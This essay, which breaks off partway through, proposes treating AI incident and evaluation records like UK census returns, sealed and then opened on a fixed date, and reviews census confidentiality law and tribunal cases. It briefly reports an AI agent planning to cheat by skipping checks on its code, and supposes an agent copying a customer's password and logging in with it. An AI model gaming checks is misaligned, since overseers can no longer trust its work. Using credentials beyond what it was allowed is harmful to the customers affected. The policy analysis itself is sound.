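# The 100-year census closure as a model for sealing and later releasing AI incident and evaluation records

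## What would be sealed, and what a seal is meant to achieve

The United Kingdom keeps individual census returns closed for about a hundred years and then opens them to everyone. The delay protects the privacy of the people who fill in the forms and still gives historians the whole record eventually. Records about artificial intelligence (AI) involve a similar conflict between secrecy and use. Companies write up what happened when a system did harm, and they and outside testers examine new systems for dangerous abilities before release, but the public sees only part of the records from each.

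A sealed archive would treat those records roughly as Britain treats the census. No such archive exists, but in the proposed design AI companies and evaluators would deposit their full records now. Only a short list of people could read them until the opening date, a day fixed in advance when all the records would become public. The time before that date is the closure period. The supplier is the person or organisation that hands over the information, by choice or under a legal duty. The main suppliers would be frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. US state laws define these models by the computing power used to train them. The custodian is the body that holds the closed records and is responsible for their safety and secrecy. An exception is a listed ground, such as a court order, for disclosing a record early.

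Sealing is attractive because a company that would never publish an embarrassing record this year might hand it over if the public could not read it for decades. Companies do seem to keep some awkward material private. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites current and former employees of leading AI companies who say that some safety research goes unpublished, partly over worries about publicity, or is held back under a long embargo. That evidence is anecdotal, and it concerns research more than accidents.

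### What the two kinds of record contain

An incident report describes an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit its operators had set. A full report includes a timeline, system logs, the names of the staff involved, a description of the safeguards that failed, and a list of the people and organisations affected. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposes similar headings in its reporting template: the type of incident, the severity of the harm, technical data, the parties affected and the circumstances.

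Logs matter most for AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) list what an investigator needs: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools. They cite a test in which an OpenAI agent planned to cheat by skipping the checks on its code. The plan was visible in the agent's chain of thought, the working text that a model writes before answering. Public databases of AI incidents usually lack such text because they rely on what is already public. A chain of thought or a browser history can also contain someone's private information, so a company may be least willing to share the records that best explain a failure.

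The archive would also take near misses, events that could have become incidents but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. If AI resembles medicine in this respect, most deposits would concern events that harmed no one and never made the news, so outsiders would not know to ask about them.

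An evaluation record documents the testing of a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. It holds the test questions, transcripts of the model's answers, the scores, any findings redacted from the published version, and the evaluator's judgement of what the results mean. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue for evaluators who work inside AI companies with employee-like access. These evaluators would also see elicitation logs (notes on how testers tried to draw out a model's full ability), agent logs and board minutes. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, covers details a suspicious reader would want to check, such as whether anyone tested earlier versions of the model without reporting the results, and which audiences saw the scores at each stage.

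Disclosure of almost any of this could hurt somebody.

| Part of the record | Who disclosure could hurt | How |
|---|---|---|
| Incident: timeline | The company | Shows how long staff knew of a fault before they acted, which helps anyone suing |
| Incident: system logs | Users, other third parties, the company | Exposes private messages and passwords; shows competitors how the product works |
| Incident: staff names | Employees | Invites blame, harassment and trouble in finding the next job |
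| Incident: failed safeguards | The public | Guides attackers while the same weakness remains open elsewhere |
| Incident: affected parties | Victims | Makes a private loss public, or marks an organisation as easy to attack |
| Evaluation: test questions | Later evaluators and those who rely on them | Lets future models train on the answers |
| Evaluation: transcripts | The public | May contain usable instructions for an attack |
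| Evaluation: scores | The company | Invites comparison with rivals that took different tests |
| Evaluation: redacted findings | The company and its partners | Gives away trade secrets or security arrangements |
| Evaluation: evaluator's judgement | The evaluator, the company | Costs the evaluator future work; damages the company's reputation |

Test questions are unusual because the harm comes from machines reading them. *EA-Graph* (2026) withholds the answers to its test of coding agents, arguing that web crawlers would collect them within weeks and spoil the test for every later user. Researchers with a good reason can request a copy, and each copy contains a unique marker string to help detect leaks. In biology, where the concern is human readers, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* warns that describing how AI might help someone create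 a biological threat can itself raise the risk.

Publishing records can mislead readers as well as create danger. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, has no figures for how much people use each product, so its entry counts are not a sound basis for ranking vendors, though readers may use them that way. The organizations that supply information also have secrets from each other. An evaluator may draw on information from both a model's developer and a business that uses the model, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes giving each the findings on its own system without the other's confidential material.

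### Sealing and its alternatives

Suppose an AI agent copies a customer's password during a test and logs in with it, and the company writes eleven pages about the event. Sealing keeps all eleven pages unaltered and sets the date from which anyone may read them. A redacted report publishes the pages with the customer's name and the method blacked out. An anonymised summary reduces them to one sentence, such as "An agent at one developer obtained and used a password." Destruction gets rid of the pages once the company has fixed the fault. Permanent secrecy keeps them in a locked store that nobody ever has to open.

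Redaction and summary are quick, and a company could publish a redacted report while depositing the full one, but readers have to trust whoever made the cuts. Charnock and colleagues foresee pressure to leave a near miss out of a summary because no harm followed, even if it revealed an important weakness. They would have evaluators state whether any redaction affects their conclusions. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* discusses having a third party read the removed material and comment on the level of risk. Both checks help, but neither gives the public the original report.

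Evaluation records could be destroyed, since the agreement between an evaluator and a developer can include rules on deleting the evaluator's notes. The agreement can also provide for escrow, where a third party holds the notes, which is already close to a seal.

A sealed record, unlike a permanently secret one, eventually opens even if nobody acts. The Federation of American Scientists (2021) describes a proposed "drop dead" date for US government secrets, a maximum age at which classification lapses without review or a formal act of declassification. Steven Garfinkel, then director of the office that oversees classification, was considering the idea in 1992 and expected the limit to be "a lot longer than twenty years". Without such a date, someone has to decide to open each file, and a busy or nervous official can put that off indefinitely.

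Nobody appears to have published a proposal for an archive of AI incident or evaluation records with a fixed opening date. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) comes closest. It describes four levels of disclosure, the last of which is "time-locked release". At that level, researchers announce immediately that they are withholding something and why, then release it when the risk has fallen or a remedy exists. But the levels apply to research products, such as code and model weights, and a restriction's date only prompts people to consider wider release, whereas a census return opens on its date without any further review.

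The sealed archive takes its opening date from the census, and its other components resemble ideas already discussed separately. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* discusses private, time-stamped repositories for research findings. In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) propose a voluntary US reporting hub where contributors could reveal their identity only to the hub's staff and share redacted accounts with one another. Their proposal doesn't include an opening date. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that a confidential expert panel review evidence too dangerous to publish on behalf of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

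### Information under compulsion and information by choice

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of reporting: mandatory reporting, which regulations require of organisations; voluntary reporting, which an agency or professional body encourages; and citizen reporting, by the public and watchdogs. In AI, citizen reporting mostly means passing on press coverage, so sealing it would achieve little.

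Those who volunteer information do so partly on the condition that it stays secret, and they can stop reporting if they no longer believe it will. They also choose what to send. Dixon and Frase found that relying on voluntary reports in healthcare left incidents missing and produced data that analysts could not compare.

Requiring companies to submit records ensures, at least on paper, that the records are supplied, but it does less to ensure their quality. Wei and Heim describe a case in which the US road safety regulator demanded documents from car makers under unclear rules. Manufacturers denied that defects existed and replied in confusing language, and one later recalled vehicles for the same problems the regulator had identified.

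The case for a seal is therefore stronger when companies volunteer records that might otherwise never leave them. Where the state can already demand a record, the main argument for sealing it is that the supplier will write more frankly. If that is false, the public loses access for no benefit. Both situations occur in AI. Evaluators who work inside a developer are there by its consent, while US and EU laws now require some incident reports and keep them confidential without setting a date for opening them.

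### Accountability now, in court and in history

People use "accountability" to mean correcting a present danger, holding someone liable, or letting historians judge what was done. Each needs disclosure at a different time.

Someone who can fix a fault has to hear of it within hours or days, though the public can wait. Charnock and colleagues recount that during a trial assessment at the AI company Anthropic, the evaluation group METR found a bug that left part of the company's AI agent activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. Private disclosure was enough for Anthropic, but a rival with the same bug would not have learned of it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sending accounts of incidents and near misses to governments, independent experts, and any developer that contributes reports of its own.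 An archive closed to all of these readers would leave such faults uncorrected.

To establish liability, courts and regulators need evidence while witnesses still remember and before the legal deadline for a claim has passed, so a record that opens after 50 years is no use to the person the system injured. Disclosure to an official who can punish may also change conduct. One study that Wei and Heim cite found that mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general cut identity theft complaints by about 10%, possibly because firms took more care. But the threat of punishment also discourages voluntary reporting, and Wei and Heim argue that this is why few systems serve both learning and punishment.

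A long seal best suits historical judgement, which can wait for decades. *Trusted Data Forever* (Frontoni, Paolanti and colleagues, 2022) lists "holding the past accountable" among the reasons why archives preserve records. Historians need those records to be complete and honestly written. *INDRA* (2026), which describes an AI tool for searching some 150 million pages of tobacco, fossil fuel and chemical industry documents, points to memos written with future discovery in mind. The writers of those memos only suspected that outsiders might one day read them, whereas suppliers to a sealed archive would know the date on which their records would be opened.

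### Six questions for any precedent

How much a precedent can teach about AI, whether it concerns census forms or pilots' reports, depends on the answers to six questions.

1. Does the promise hold in law? A custodian can promise secrecy in good faith and then lose in court. The firmest protection is a statutory bar, a law that forbids an official to disclose certain information, usually on pain of prosecution. Charnock and colleagues note that board minutes and incident reports may become subject to compelled disclosure once a company shares them, which is a reason for a company not to share them.

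2. Does it make suppliers more candid? Wei and Heim report that fear of identification and reprisal is a main reason why individuals keep quiet, and that the fear persists even in anonymous systems. A sound promise that nobody believes will not change what people write.

3. Does release come in time to be useful? Developers replace AI models within a few years, so a technical lesson may be out of date long before a distant opening date, even if the historical interest has grown.

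4. Do the records survive? Digital logs need software that can still read them and a custodian that outlives the company. They also need proof that nobody has altered them. One technique that *Evaluation Cards* mentions is the cryptographic commitment, a short code published at the start that would later expose any change to the file.

5. Who decides the exceptions? If the supplier does, it can release what flatters it and hold back the rest. For his own scheme Navaie proposes a committee whose members sign each restriction by name, with appeals going to a second committee in which at least half the members had no part in the original decision.

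6. Does time in fact remove the sensitivity? An engineer's embarrassment fades, and the answers to a test that nobody uses any more are harmless. Instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous could do as much damage in a century as they would today. Staged release, which means publishing different parts of one record on different dates, would let the harmless parts out first, but somebody then has to judge which parts those are.

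## UK census returns: how the 100-year closure works

In England and Wales, no Act of Parliament sets a 100-year limit on the closure of census returns. The returns stay closed because disclosing them is a crime with no end date, because a minister has repeatedly let the statistics office keep them, and because governments have intended to stop giving that permission once the returns are 100 years old. Many people mistakenly believe that the 100-year period is set by law. Tharston Past, a local history website, says that under the Census Act 1920, as amended in 1991, it is an offence to disclose personal details from the returns until 100 years after the census.

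### How the promise acquired a date

Censuses up to 1851 carried no promise of confidentiality, but later ones did, according to Edith Pitt, a junior health minister quoted in Hansard (1962), the official record of Parliament. Under the wording of the 1911 form, which another minister quoted in Hansard (2003), officials would treat the contents as confidential, disclose nothing about individuals and use the returns only for statistical tables. They could not use them even to prove someone's age for an old age pension. The 1921 form described the answers as "strictly confidential", according to the First-tier Tribunal (2012), which hears freedom of information appeals. Neither form gave an end date for the secrecy.

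The official reason for keeping researchers out was not always confidentiality. In 1913, an MP asked when the 1861 and 1871 returns would move to the Record Office so that the public could search them, and was told that the office didn't have the space (Hansard, 1913).

In *Barrett v Information Commissioner and The Office for National Statistics* (2008), a case about one family's 1921 return, the Information Tribunal traced the 100-year figure to a 1957 answer by Dennis Vosper, then Minister of Health, about the 1861 returns. Vosper said that, given the undertaking of 1861, it would "hardly be justifiable on any line of argument" to open them to the public in less than 100 years. The tribunal took this as a policy of release after 100 years, though the words it quoted only rule out earlier release.

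In 1961 staff of the General Register Office, which ran the census, wrote a paper for a Public Record Office (now the National Archives) committee that was discussing what to do with the forms and enumerators' books from 1861 to 1951. According to the paper, outsiders had seldom seen these records, and then only with the agreement, or implied agreement, of the people concerned or their descendants. The committee recommended keeping the records and letting the public inspect them after 100 years. The decisions to keep the returns and to open them therefore came together, which matters for AI records too, because a company with no duty to keep a file may delete it.

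Ministers took longer to commit themselves. In Hansard (1961), Enoch Powell, then Minister of Health, assured an MP who wanted the 1961 forms destroyed that their confidentiality was "absolute". A few months later, researchers complained that the 1861 returns were still closed after a hundred years. Pitt told MPs that the pledge did not necessarily last for ever and that "perhaps at the end of a hundred years the matter might be considered".

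The 100-year closure became formal in 1966. Under the Public Records Act 1958, most government records opened after 50 years (Parliament cut this to 30 in 1967). Section 5(1) allowed the Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for public records, to set a different period for a particular class of records. His Instrument No. 12 of 1966 set 100 years for census returns, on the ground that householders had supplied the information in strict confidence.

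Sources disagree about which censuses Instrument 12 covered. Tim Holt, head of the Office for National Statistics (ONS), wrote in a letter printed in Hansard (1997) that it covered every census from 1911 to 1991. The Barrett panel held that it applied only to returns in the Public Record Office's custody, which excluded 1921 and everything after. The instrument doesn't settle the matter, because its schedule prescribes 100 years without naming any census, as a minister explained in Hansard (1999). In any case, the Freedom of Information Act 2000 repealed part of section 5, and the First-tier Tribunal found that after the repeal "there was no longer a statutory 100 year rule". The 1911 returns were already at the archive, so they could open early.

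Of the censuses from 1901 to 1991, only those of 1981 and 1991 told householders on the form that their returns would be closed for 100 years, according to a Treasury minister in Hansard (1998). People who filled in the 1921 form were promised strict confidence with no end date, and the government chose the date later, when many of them were dead.

Nobody seems to have recorded why the closure period was set at 100 years. Anthony Camp of the Society of Genealogists, in a 1993 talk that he later sent to the 30 Year Rule Review (2008), quoted historians who thought the closing date had "gradually crept up to 100 years". The Barrett panel called the move from 50 years to 100 a significant change that didn't appear consistent with the spirit of freedom of information law, and said it had received no explanation for the figure. Presumably the reason was that nearly everyone on the forms would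 be dead after a century, though a baby counted in 1921 could have been alive in 2022.

### The mechanism in England and Wales

Under the *Census Act 1920*, anyone who refuses to answer a census question or answers it falsely risks a fine, with exceptions for questions about religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

Section 8 of the 1920 Act originally contained the statutory bar on disclosure. In 1982 a minister told MPs that the census regulations and the Official Secrets Act 1911 also protected the returns (Hansard, 1982). The *Census (Confidentiality) Act 1991* rewrote the offence to cover current and former staff, contractors and contractors' employees. It also made it a crime to pass on census information that the person knew had been leaked. The maximum sentence was two years in prison.

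In April 2008 the returns passed from the Registrar General, who had run the census, to a new Statistics Board, also known as the UK Statistics Authority. The ONS is its executive office. For England and Wales, section 39 of the *Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007* now forbids the Board's members and staff, and anyone who has received personal information from the Board, from disclosing that information. The maximum prison sentence is still two years, and the section has no expiry date.

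Section 44 of the Freedom of Information Act exempts any information whose disclosure another law prohibits. It covers closed census returns because disclosing them is a crime. The exemption is absolute, so neither the ONS nor a tribunal may weigh the public interest in releasing them.

Under section 3(4) of the Public Records Act, as it stood when the two tribunals considered it, departments had to transfer records selected for preservation to the archive within 30 years. A department could keep them longer for administrative purposes or another special reason if the Lord Chancellor approved after hearing from an advisory council, as a minister explained in Hansard (2004). For the census, these approvals have usually lasted ten years. A 1985 approval covered the 1921 and 1951 returns, a 1992 approval covered the 1961 returns, and a 1996 approval renewed the 1985 one, according to a list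 in Hansard (1999). A later approval, which included the 1921 returns, ran from January 2006 to 2015.

The closure ends when the approvals end, because the Board then has a legal duty to transfer the returns, and section 39 of the *Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007* allows any disclosure that another Act requires. The First-tier Tribunal added that the 2007 Act "does not apply to the National Archive", but it didn't discuss the words in section 39 that bind anyone who receives information from the Board. Section 40 is at least part of the reason the returns can be released, because the absolute exemption no longer applies once another public authority holds the information on its own account.

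This arrangement favours opening because keeping the returns closed takes a fresh decision every decade or so, and if a Lord Chancellor forgot to make one, the duty to transfer would revive. But nothing in section 3(4) stops a Lord Chancellor from approving another ten years of closure after the first hundred. In a second letter printed in Hansard (1997), Holt wrote that there were "currently no plans" to deposit the 1921, 1951 or 1961 returns by a specified date. The opening date was a policy that the government could have changed without going to Parliament.

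Ministers could also have shortened the closure while Instrument 12 was in force. Family historians asked for a shorter closure and an MP suggested 75 years, but the Lord Chancellor kept it at 100, according to Hansard (1999). From 1999 to 2003, however, he approved 652 applications to shorten the closure of other departmental records.

Scotland comes closer to the popular belief. National Records of Scotland explains that the Freedom of Information (Scotland) Act 2002 exempts personal census data from disclosure for 100 years. Section 8 of the 1920 Act, which now makes disclosure a crime only in Scotland, does not cover information whose exemption has expired. The criminal ban therefore ends on a date fixed in law, without a minister having to let a permission lapse. An AI archive that wanted suppliers and historians to rely on the opening date would do better to copy the Scottish version.

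### Barrett and Smyrl

Two family historians tested the English rules while the 1921 returns were still closed. In June 2006 David Barrett asked the ONS for the record of his great-uncle and aunt, George and Elizabeth Barrett, of 9 Green Lane, Thatcham. The ONS refused a month later, arguing that the record might be personal data, that householders had given the information in confidence, and that the law forbade disclosure. Barrett asked for an internal review, heard nothing, and complained to the Information Commissioner, who regulates freedom of information. The ONS then carried out the review that December but didn't send him the result. In October 2007 the Commissioner upheld the refusal because section 8 of the Census Act barred disclosure.

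Barrett appealed, arguing that there was no reason to withhold the record and that the rules on release were unfair. The ONS relied on a statement from its director of census, Glen Watson. Watson said that if people came to think anyone could request their answers, there was "a real risk" that confidence would suffer, response rates would fall and the statistics would become less accurate.

The Information Tribunal ruled unanimously against Barrett. It found that personal census information included information about the dead, and that nobody had identified any lawful authority for releasing it. The Act didn't define lawful authority. The panel thought that a direction from the Chancellor of the Exchequer or a court order might count, but that the consent of the person concerned would not be enough by itself. The Freedom of Information Act could not supply the authority either, because the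 test in section 44 is whether disclosure "otherwise than under this Act" is unlawful.

The panel still had some sympathy for him. The ONS had also relied on an exemption for information that an authority intends to publish later, which applies only if it is reasonable to wait. George and Elizabeth Barrett were both dead, and the panel found it "questionable" whether withholding their record until 2021 would be reasonable, but it had already decided the case on the absolute exemption.

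Steven Smyrl had better legal arguments. In July 2010, acting for the Council of Irish Genealogical Organisations, he asked for the 1921 census data on Theophilus Collins Baldwin (1847–1948), who had lived and kept business premises in Deal, Kent. The ONS refused without looking for the record, and the Commissioner upheld the refusal. The entry would have been difficult to find anyway, because a wartime fire had destroyed the index and the papers were fragile.

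Smyrl first argued that information about someone dead since 1948 was not "personal information" under section 39. The First-tier Tribunal disagreed. It reasoned that the Data Protection Act 1998 applied expressly to living individuals, so the drafters of the 2007 Act knew how to write that limit and had left it out.

He then argued that the Freedom of Information Act fell within the exception for disclosures that another enactment requires. The panel answered, as in Barrett, that the words "otherwise than under this Act" prevent anyone from using the Freedom of Information Act to defeat a statutory bar.

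His third argument was that no statute required the government to withhold census records for 100 years. The panel agreed that no statute set that figure, but this didn't help his case, because the Act let the Lord Chancellor approve keeping the returns beyond 30 years and decide how long the delay should be.

Smyrl's last argument was that withholding the 1921 returns was unfair, because householders had received no promise of permanent secrecy and the government had opened the 1911 returns early. The panel accepted that there had been no such promise, but answered that the 1911 returns had been at the archive since 1966, where no prohibition applied to them. It also saw no contradiction between a bar on disclosure and a plan to open the 1921 returns in 2022, because their transfer to the archive would lift the bar. The panel had no jurisdiction over whether the Lord Chancellor's decisions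 were reasonable or consistent. It unanimously dismissed the appeal in April 2012.

These rulings are reassuring for a supplier. Two determined applicants asked about people long dead and couldn't get a single entry, even though one panel doubted the length of the closure and the other accepted that no statute set it. But the tribunal that hears requests for the records can't review the decision that keeps them closed, which is discouraging for anyone who thinks the closure is too long.

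### What section 39 covers and what it lets through

Section 39 protects any information that identifies a "particular person", which is defined to include a body corporate, so a company has the same protection as a householder. It also protects information that a reader could combine with something already published to deduce the person's identity, so removing the name may not be enough.

Section 39(4) contains a fairly long list of exceptions. The High Court examined the list in *R (Ali and SJ) v Minister for the Cabinet Office* (2012), where Sir Michael Scholar, then chair of the Board, gave evidence about how the Board used most of the exceptions.

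| Exception in section 39(4) | Practice, according to the evidence in 2012 |
|---|---|
| (a) Another enactment requires or permits the disclosure | Requests had been for statistical purposes only |
| (b) An assimilated obligation (retained EU law) requires it; in 2012, a European Community obligation | Requests had been for statistical purposes only |
| (c) The Board needs it to carry out its own functions | The Board checks that each request is lawful |
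| (d) The information is already lawfully public | The Board sends people to the existing source |
| (e) A court orders it | The Board contests applications as far as the law allows |
| (f) It is for a criminal investigation or criminal proceedings, in the UK or abroad | The Board refuses unless a court orders disclosure |
| (h) The person to whom the information relates consents | Not covered in the evidence |
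| (i) It is to an approved researcher | Statistical research only, with measures to protect the data |

The missing item, (g), allowed disclosure to an intelligence service in the interests of national security. Parliament repealed it in December 2008, according to the notes to the *Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007*. Such disclosure may still be possible, because (a) allows any disclosure that another Act permits.

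Exception (h) now allows disclosure with the consent of the person to whom the information relates. The Barrett panel had read the 1920 Act to mean that consent alone could not make disclosure lawful. The exception doesn't mention descendants, whose consent was enough in Pitt's day. It would not have helped Barrett or Smyrl, because they were asking about people who had died.

### Ali and SJ: census data and the police

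Mohammed Ali had filled in his 2011 census form and worried that exception (f) would let the Board send his details abroad for a foreign investigation into a minor offence. SJ, a refugee from Afghanistan, had refused to fill in his form because he feared his details might reach the Afghan authorities. He also worried about the United States because Lockheed Martin UK, a census contractor, had an American parent company. Both men asked the High Court to declare the exception incompatible with the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. SJ also relied on the EU's data protection directive.

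Their main argument was that information the state collects under threat of prosecution deserves especially strong protection. Section 39 contained no criteria for using exception (f), such as the seriousness of the crime, so nobody could predict when the Board would disclose information or judge whether a disclosure was proportionate. The Act also did not require the Board to warn people about a request and let them object.

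The government agreed that any disclosure of census answers needed a very clear justification, but argued that the Data Protection Act, the Human Rights Act and the Board's published policy provided the safeguards. Under that policy, the Board would never volunteer personal information for a non-statistical purpose, would refuse every request it lawfully could, and would fight any legal challenge.

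Mr Justice Beatson dismissed the claim. He held that the safeguards did not all have to be in the section that created the power, and that section 39, read with data protection law, was predictable enough even without the Board's policy. The policy was "an important additional safeguard" because it put every police request before a court, which would have to consider the person's privacy. He also held that the EU directive did not cover the state's activities in criminal law. But he suggested that the Board set out its policy and the legal framework in a single document.

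Both sides had agreed that if the exception turned out to be too wide, the judge should not read it narrowly to fix it, because anything he removed from the exceptions would become a crime for the Board's staff.

The record of actual requests was more reassuring for census respondents than the text of the Act. Since the Act came into force, the Board had refused every request from police forces and defendants, and Scholar knew of three cases in which someone had then gone to court. In the first, the police obtained an order from Leeds Crown Court for a 1961 form, but agreed to suspend it after accepting that other sources would meet their needs. The second, a family court order, ended in much the same way. In the third, a defendant obtained a summons for a 1981 form that allowed the Board to black out anything about people other than the defendant and relatives. The form contained information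 only about such people, so the Board disclosed nothing.

Much of this depends on the Board's attitude. Chris Pounder, a data protection trainer, asked in Information Age, "What happens when the board members change?" The judgment partly addresses his concern, because privacy law would still bind a Board more willing to disclose. But such a Board could lawfully hand over a form without waiting for a court order if the disclosure was proportionate. The judge also noted that Parliament had given the Board a discretion, and that a body that always refuses to use its discretion may be acting unlawfully. In practice, census responses have been kept more secret than the Act requires, and possibly more secret than it allows.

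Officials used to be less strict about confidentiality. In 1926 they gave extracts from the 1911 and 1921 returns to solicitors tracing the next of kin in an inheritance case. The 1911 form had promised that the returns would be used only for statistics, so this broke the promise as written, though most people would think the purpose harmless. Watson said in evidence in Barrett that officials occasionally supplied information for family trees, inheritance claims and age-related benefits, but never whole census records.

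At least one release came much later, in 2001, when the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, received personal information from the 1961 census. Scholar told the High Court that the Board would refuse the same request today. The judge couldn't see how it could refuse if the Commission had a statutory power to require the information. Scholar also gave evidence that there had been no disclosures for non-statistical purposes since the 2007 Act came into force.

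### The fire of 1942 and the opening of 1922's neighbour

The 1921 returns opened on schedule in January 2022. A fire in 1942 destroyed the 1931 returns, and there was no census in 1941, so the next returns due to open are those of 1951, in January 2052 if the policy holds.

The statutory bar forbids officials to disclose the returns, but it doesn't require a second copy in another building, and closed records have no readers who might have made one. Preservation also costs money long after the people who supplied the information have died. In 1999 the government put the cost of storing and maintaining the enumerators' books for 1841 to 1911 at £225,000 a year. Later censuses also exist as computer data, and according to a National Archives catalogue entry for the 1966 census, all census datasets have been selected for preservation.

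The returns from the summer 1921 census opened in January 2022 because the ONS counts the 100 years from the end of the census year, as it had explained when refusing an earlier request. They appeared through Findmypast, a commercial family history site, and reading them online could still cost money even though the legal restriction had ended.

### Why the government kept the bar

Defenders of the closure usually argue that it makes people answer honestly. A minister told MPs in 1999 that the credibility of the undertaking was "crucial to maintaining the quality of the information collected", and Watson made the same case in Barrett. The claim is plausible, and SJ did refuse to answer because he distrusted the exceptions. But neither the minister nor Watson offered a measurement of the effect. For most of the twentieth century people filled in their forms without any promise of 100 years'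 closure, and they faced a fine if they didn't, so a high response rate can't show how much the promise contributed.

The government could have written the 100-year closure into law when the Freedom of Information Act came into force. The Act gave ministers power to repeal or relax older secrecy provisions, and the Department for Constitutional Affairs reviewed them all. Out-Law's *210 reasons to refuse a Freedom of Information request* reports that 210 provisions conflicted with the new Act. The department planned to amend 40 and put time limits on another 19. Some of the limits under discussion ran to 100 years, according to Hansard (2004), but the department left the census bar without a limit.

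The department's reasons, as quoted by the Barrett panel, were that recent census forms had promised no early release and that government policy was to open the returns after 100 years "and not before". The department's first general criterion for keeping any statutory bar was that it protected information obtained under compulsion, as census answers plainly were. On that reasoning, an AI company that reports an incident under a legal duty would have a good claim to a statutory bar, while one that volunteers its records would need some other ground.

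## When closed returns open early, or only by consent

The 1911 census of England and Wales opened three years early. Its returns had been at the archive since 1966, and the statutory bar that protected later returns did not cover them. In December 2003 a minister still expected the closure to last the full hundred years. Hansard's *census 1911* records him telling MPs that the National Archives was considering how to make the returns available after that.

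The Freedom of Information Act removed the legal basis for that closure, but the government kept the old date as a matter of policy. In *1911 Census*, a parliamentary motion with 44 signatures, Hancock (2006) pointed out the discrepancy and urged the Information Commissioner to publish his advice. Less than four weeks later, the Commissioner ruled on a request that the archive had refused the year before.

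### One house in Bottesford

The request was for the 1911 entry for 12 High Street, Bottesford, in Leicestershire. According to *Freedom of Information* (Verkaik, 2006), the form gave the names, ages, occupations, marital status, birthplaces and nationality of two people, and their relationship to the head of the family. They were 10 and 43 in 1911, so they would have been 105 and 138 by the time of the ruling. The archive agreed that both were probably dead but still refused the request under section 41 of the Act, which exempts information obtained from someone else if somebody could sue for breach of confidence over its release. In the archive's view, the census collector had received the details in confidence, and that confidence still applied after the people in the household had died.

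The Commissioner, Richard Thomas, rejected this in December 2006. Section 41 applies only if a court would find a breach, and Thomas thought the courts had changed their approach. He took *Campbell v Mirror Group Newspapers*, a House of Lords case about press coverage of the model Naomi Campbell's drug treatment, to mean that the test was now whether disclosure would misuse the information. The Bottesford details were already available in other public records, so he saw no misuse. More generally, he was not satisfied that people would normally expect less sensitive facts to be kept confidential when releasing them invaded nobody's privacy.

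That reasoning should worry a company that deposits an incident report relying only on a confidentiality agreement. The wording of the promise on the 1911 form was the same 95 years later, but the law that gave it force had changed, and the law behind a confidentiality agreement could change too.

Thomas tried to limit the ruling. The 1911 census also asked about "infirmity", and he said that section 41 would still cover health information. He checked that the Bottesford form contained none. The ICO's *National Archives* (2006), his office's summary of the case, states that the ruling "is not - and cannot be" a decision to disclose the whole census, and that the archive must consider each request on its own merits.

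Treating millions of entries separately was hardly practical. At first the archive's staff looked up single addresses for a fee, according to *The 1911 Census*, a website about the returns. In April 2007 the archive chose the company brightsolid to put the returns online. They began to appear on 13 January 2009, county by county, and readers paid for each view.

The first release covered about 80% of the people, with another nine million to follow in the coming months, as Digital Trends reported. The archive held back three kinds of detail until 2012: infirmity and other health information, family relationships that people would usually have kept secret, and information about very young children born in prison. *Census money machine rolls out early* gives their opening date as the first working day of that year. These details kept their original date, while the rest came out three years sooner.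 This kind of staged release was fairly easy because the standard form had a separate column for infirmity, which the archive could hide on every page. It would be harder with a prose account of an AI failure, which has no such column.

### Why the 1921 returns stayed closed

Less than a year after ordering the release of the Bottesford entry, the same Commissioner upheld a refusal to give David Barrett a 1921 entry that was no more intrusive. The Information Tribunal noted that the Commissioner had given his views on confidence in Barrett's case too, as guidance for the statistics office and the public. Those views could not affect the result, because the statutory bar still covered the 1921 returns. The result depended on who held the records and had little to do with their age or contents.

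Guy Etchells, a campaigner for the release of old records, thought the 1911 solution would work for later censuses. In *Freedom of Information*, Etchells (2009) called for the government to open the returns from 1921 to 1971 with private details removed. He had heard from people trying to trace their families after Britain shipped them overseas as children. Some of them, or their parents, were presumably in the closed returns, so the closure was hurting people it was meant to protect.

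According to Etchells, the government always answered that early release would break its promise to householders. He believed the 2007 Act already allowed early release. In a sense it did, since the Lord Chancellor could have stopped approving the delay, but no freedom of information request could force him to.

### The 1939 Register: opening as people die

Etchells had more success with a different record. On 29 September 1939, soon after the Second World War began, the government registered the civilian population of England and Wales so that it could issue identity cards and, later, ration books. The National Archives' *How to look for records of... 1939 Register* puts the number registered at around 40 million. The register is the fullest survey of the population between 1921 and 1951.

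The National Registration Act 1939 made it an offence for the register's staff to publish what they learned about people through their work. The offence had no expiry date, but it lasted less than 13 years because it was part of a wartime law, which Parliament repealed in 1952. The National Health Service (NHS) still used the register to keep track of patients until 1991.

In January 2009 Etchells asked the NHS Information Centre, which then held the register, for the entries at one address. According to the First-tier Tribunal (2010), the centre refused, arguing that the information was personal, that people had given it in confidence and that it was due for publication later. During the Commissioner's investigation, the centre dropped the last two arguments and told him that some of the people were dead. He ordered the release of their entries because data protection law covers only the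 living and the centre was no longer claiming any other exemption. He let it withhold the entries of people still alive.

Etchells appealed to get those as well. He argued first that the entries no longer counted as "data", because MPs had been told in 1953 that national registration was "wholly abandoned". The panel disagreed, because the information was held on a computer and holding it there counted as processing under the Data Protection Act 1998.

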